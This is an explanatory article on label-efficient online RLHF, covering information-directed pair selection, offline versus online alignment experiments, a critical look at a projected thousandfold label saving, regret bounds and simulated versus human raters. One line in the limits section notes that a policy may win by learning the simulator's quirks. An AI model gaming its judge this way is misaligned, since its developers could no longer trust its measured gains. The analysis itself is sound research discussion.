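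Earlier work by some of the same researchers found a better rule than choosing the pair with the greatest variance. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) left the policy unchanged and used the choices only to train a reward model, which then picked the best of 100 responses. The maximum-variance rule did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which draws two heads at random and compares the response that each scores highest. Double Thompson sampling therefore uses labels to compare responses that might be the best available, while maximum variance can use them to determine how bad a poor response is.

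The weakness may matter less when the policy itself improves, because fewer of its 16 responses are then poor. Asghari and colleagues report no comparison of the two rules in the new setting.

### A tenfold saving in labels

All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF, and the information-directed method did best. Offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 choices to reach the win rate that the information-directed method reached with fewer than 20,000. The team says earlier work reduced the data needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts. However, Dwaracherla and colleagues had already reported a reduction of about tenfold in the data needed to match what random pairs achieved after 30,000 queries.

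Offline and online RLHF differ in more than the timing of the labels in this experiment. The offline update has no nudge, and it trains the policy on two random responses per prompt. The online method also trains on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated reward out of 16, and after each labelled batch it does the same for 64 more prompts that receive no labels. Some of the saving in labels may therefore come from making more use of the reward model.

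It also takes far more sampling per label. The online and information-directed methods generate 32 responses for every choice, 16 for the labelled prompt and 16 for an unlabelled one. Offline RLHF generates about four, two for the label and two for the policy update. At the point where the methods match, 20,000 choices require roughly 640,000 responses, compared with 800,000 for offline RLHF's 200,000 choices, so using a tenth of the labels reduces generation by only about a fifth.

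The difference between the online and information-directed methods is easier to interpret because they share the nudge, the sampling and the updates, and differ mainly in which pair goes to the simulator. Their reward heads also differ in shape, but the team found that the more complex head did not help the other methods. The information-directed method's lead is fairly good evidence that the choice of pair matters in itself.

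### Fresh responses and fresh labels

An older experiment at Google DeepMind helps to explain why feedback during training is worth more, although it tested a narrower idea. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained offline and online policies from the same comparisons, labelled by an 11-billion-parameter gold model. They trained the offline policy directly on the comparisons with the IPO loss. For the online policy, they first trained a proxy preference model on the comparisons, then used it to label pairs of the current policy's responses and applied the same loss. Online training therefore used fresh responses but no new gold labels.

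It still did better. On summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations, online training gave a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and a higher peak. Both kinds of policy eventually declined. The team tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so tuning does not explain the gap. Tang and colleagues then tested five other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
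|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more kinds of response | Train offline on the online run's own data, shuffled | Little improvement, except on chatbot conversations |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Win rate stayed low |
| Offline policies rank pairs less accurately | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Little relation, and offline policies ranked better than online ones |
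| The loss contrasts two responses | Train the policy only to imitate the winner | Gap remained on two of three tasks |
| The policy is too small | Enlarge it from 770 million to 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly but remained |

The most informative test shuffled the data from the online run. Training on the data in their original order reproduces that run exactly. Light shuffling did no harm, but thorough shuffling removed most of the online run's advantage. A comparison apparently helps most when the policy is still likely to write the responses in it. Offline training also went better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT policy, the starting point for training. Ai2 later found the same in its DPO experiments.

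None of this directly explains the tenfold saving, because the offline baseline of Asghari and colleagues already trains its policy on fresh responses scored by a reward model. The baseline counts as online by the 2024 experiment's definition, but it gets no fresh labels. Tang and colleagues found that their proxy model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original comparisons, and new labels on current responses can correct such errors as they appear. The saving probably comes from this correction, together with better-chosen pairs and fuller use of the reward model.

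### The projected thousandfold gain

To estimate what would happen with more data, the team fitted a curve to the win rates of the offline and information-directed methods:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here n is the number of choices, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The curve crosses 50% at n = a and then approaches 100%. Doubling the number of choices multiplies the remaining gap to 100% by 2^(−b).

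The gain in data efficiency is the number of offline choices m needed to match n information-directed choices, divided by n. Write a₀ and b₀ for the offline constants and a₁ and b₁ for the others. Setting the two win rates equal gives

$$m = a_0\left(\frac{n}{a_1}\right)^{\rho}, \qquad \frac{m}{n} \propto n^{\rho-1}, \qquad \rho = \frac{b_1}{b_0}$$

So the projected gain grows as a power of n, and that power depends only on ρ, the ratio of the two exponents. Between 20,000 and 1 million choices, n grows by a factor of 50, while the projected gain grows from 10 to 1,000, a factor of 100. This means ρ − 1 = log 100 / log 50, so ρ is about 2.18. The figures are rounded, so the fitted ratio may be slightly different.

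The next table keeps the gain at 20,000 choices fixed at 10 and varies the ratio.

| Ratio of exponents | Gain at 100,000 choices | Gain at 1 million | Offline choices matched by 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 million |
| 1.5 | 22 | 71 | 71 million |
| 2.0 | 50 | 500 | 500 million |
| 2.18 | 66 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 2.5 | 112 | 3,500 | 3.5 billion |

If the true offline exponent were 10% higher than the fitted one, the gain at 1 million would be about 460. The offline curve is also harder to extend because it has to hold for 5,000 times as many choices as the team collected, from 200,000 to a billion, compared with at least five times as many for the information-directed curve.

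When the curve is flat, a small error in the win rate becomes a large error in the number of choices. If the offline win rate is 70% and b is 0.1, raising it to 71% takes 40% more choices. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of a win rate could be as high as 1.6 points, though using the same prompts for both methods cancels some of this error.

The shape of the curve is also an assumption. It allows both methods to approach a win rate of 100%, but on some prompts a trained policy cannot improve on the starting policy. If the starting policy already answers "Positive" to the question about vegetables, a trained policy can at best match it, which counts as 50%. If a tenth of the prompts were like this, the win rate could never exceed 95%. Both curves would flatten near that ceiling, where the number of offline choices needed to match a given win rate would depend on tiny differences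 in win rate.

The projection could also be too low. At high win rates, the fitted curve implies that the underlying reward grows with log n. Aouad and colleagues' limit for pairs chosen in advance grows only with the square root of log n, which would make the offline method fall behind faster. If offline training eventually stopped improving, no number of offline choices would be enough to catch up, and the ratio would be meaningless. The thousandfold gain is therefore better read as a sign that the two curves were diverging within the measured range than as a forecast of how many labels a developer could save.

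Other limits affect even the tenfold result. The same simulator labels the pairs and decides which policy wins, so a policy can score better by learning the simulator's quirks faster. All the runs used one policy size, so they don't show whether a larger policy would gain more or less from well-chosen labels. The team says it did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce its results, and the prompts come from Google's own collection.

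### Regret bounds for online exploration

Theorists study the same problem by bounding regret, the total reward a learner loses over T rounds by not using the best policy from the start. Each round yields one comparison. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Several earlier methods use a principle called optimism, which treats an uncertain response as good until the data show otherwise. Their regret bounds grow with √T but also contain a factor exponential in the largest possible reward divided by the KL coefficient β. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) proved that such a factor comes from the methods themselves, so a tighter analysis would not remove it.

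Their first example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. One optimistic method, VPO, draws both responses in each comparison from the current policy. If the best response is missing from the early comparisons, VPO can assign the highest plausible reward to the other two and the lowest to the missing one. The policy then almost never produces the best response, so VPO keeps comparing the other two with each other. With a probability of at least 16%, this lasts for ½·exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward. When r_max/β is 20, that is about 240 million comparisons.

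Comparing each new response with one from a fixed reference policy has a different flaw. If the reference is weak, the new response nearly always wins, and the labels don't show which of several good responses is best. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the opponent improves too. They prove that regret then grows at most in proportion to

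$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

apart from factors that grow only polynomially with the largest reward and the number of responses. For the small β used in InstructGPT, about 0.02, halving the average loss takes about four times as many comparisons. For β = 1, it takes eight times as many.

The proof covers a fixed list of responses with no prompts, and its bound grows with the length of the list, which is enormous for ordinary text. Later work replaces the list with numerical features of each response. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a bonus to response pairs with features that past comparisons cover poorly, and derive a bound that depends on how well the collected data cover the feature space. They assume the true reward is a linear function of known features.

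These results support the idea that badly chosen comparisons can waste enormous numbers of labels. They do not apply to the maximum-variance rule in the DeepMind experiment, and they are no reason to expect a ratio of exponents near 2.2.

### Simulated raters and people

People may not answer hard questions as readily as a simulator does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that choosing comparisons only for their informativeness can select ones that are hard for people to judge. Raters also differ in reliability, and a statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes methods that choose the rater as well as the comparison, a decision that does not arise with a single simulator.

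In *AERO*, an independent group (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) tests a related method on smaller models. The method uses an ensemble of reward models to decide which prompts need an outside label, a step that Asghari and colleagues had left for future research. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model votes for the response it scores highest. Prompts with split votes go to the outside judge. For the other prompts, the ensemble labels a pair itself, and those labels train only the policy so that the ensemble doesn't learn from its own predictions. The method also discards pairs in which the ensemble predicts that either response is about equally likely to be preferred, which might spare human raters some of the hardest comparisons.

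This method gave higher win rates than online DPO for the same number of outside labels, with both a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen comparison covered up to 30,000 labels. The method's lead over SEA, an earlier method that also chooses pairs by uncertainty, was smaller. The result supports collecting labels where reward models disagree, but it does not test the thousandfold projection, and the outside judge was again a reward model.

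Bai and colleagues did use people, and their crowdworkers preferred the policy trained partly on newer comparisons, which supports collecting fresh feedback. But both policies had the same number of comparisons, so the experiment does not show how many labels fresh feedback would save. It also did not compare selecting pairs by disagreement with selecting them at random, where a person's difficulty in answering would matter most.
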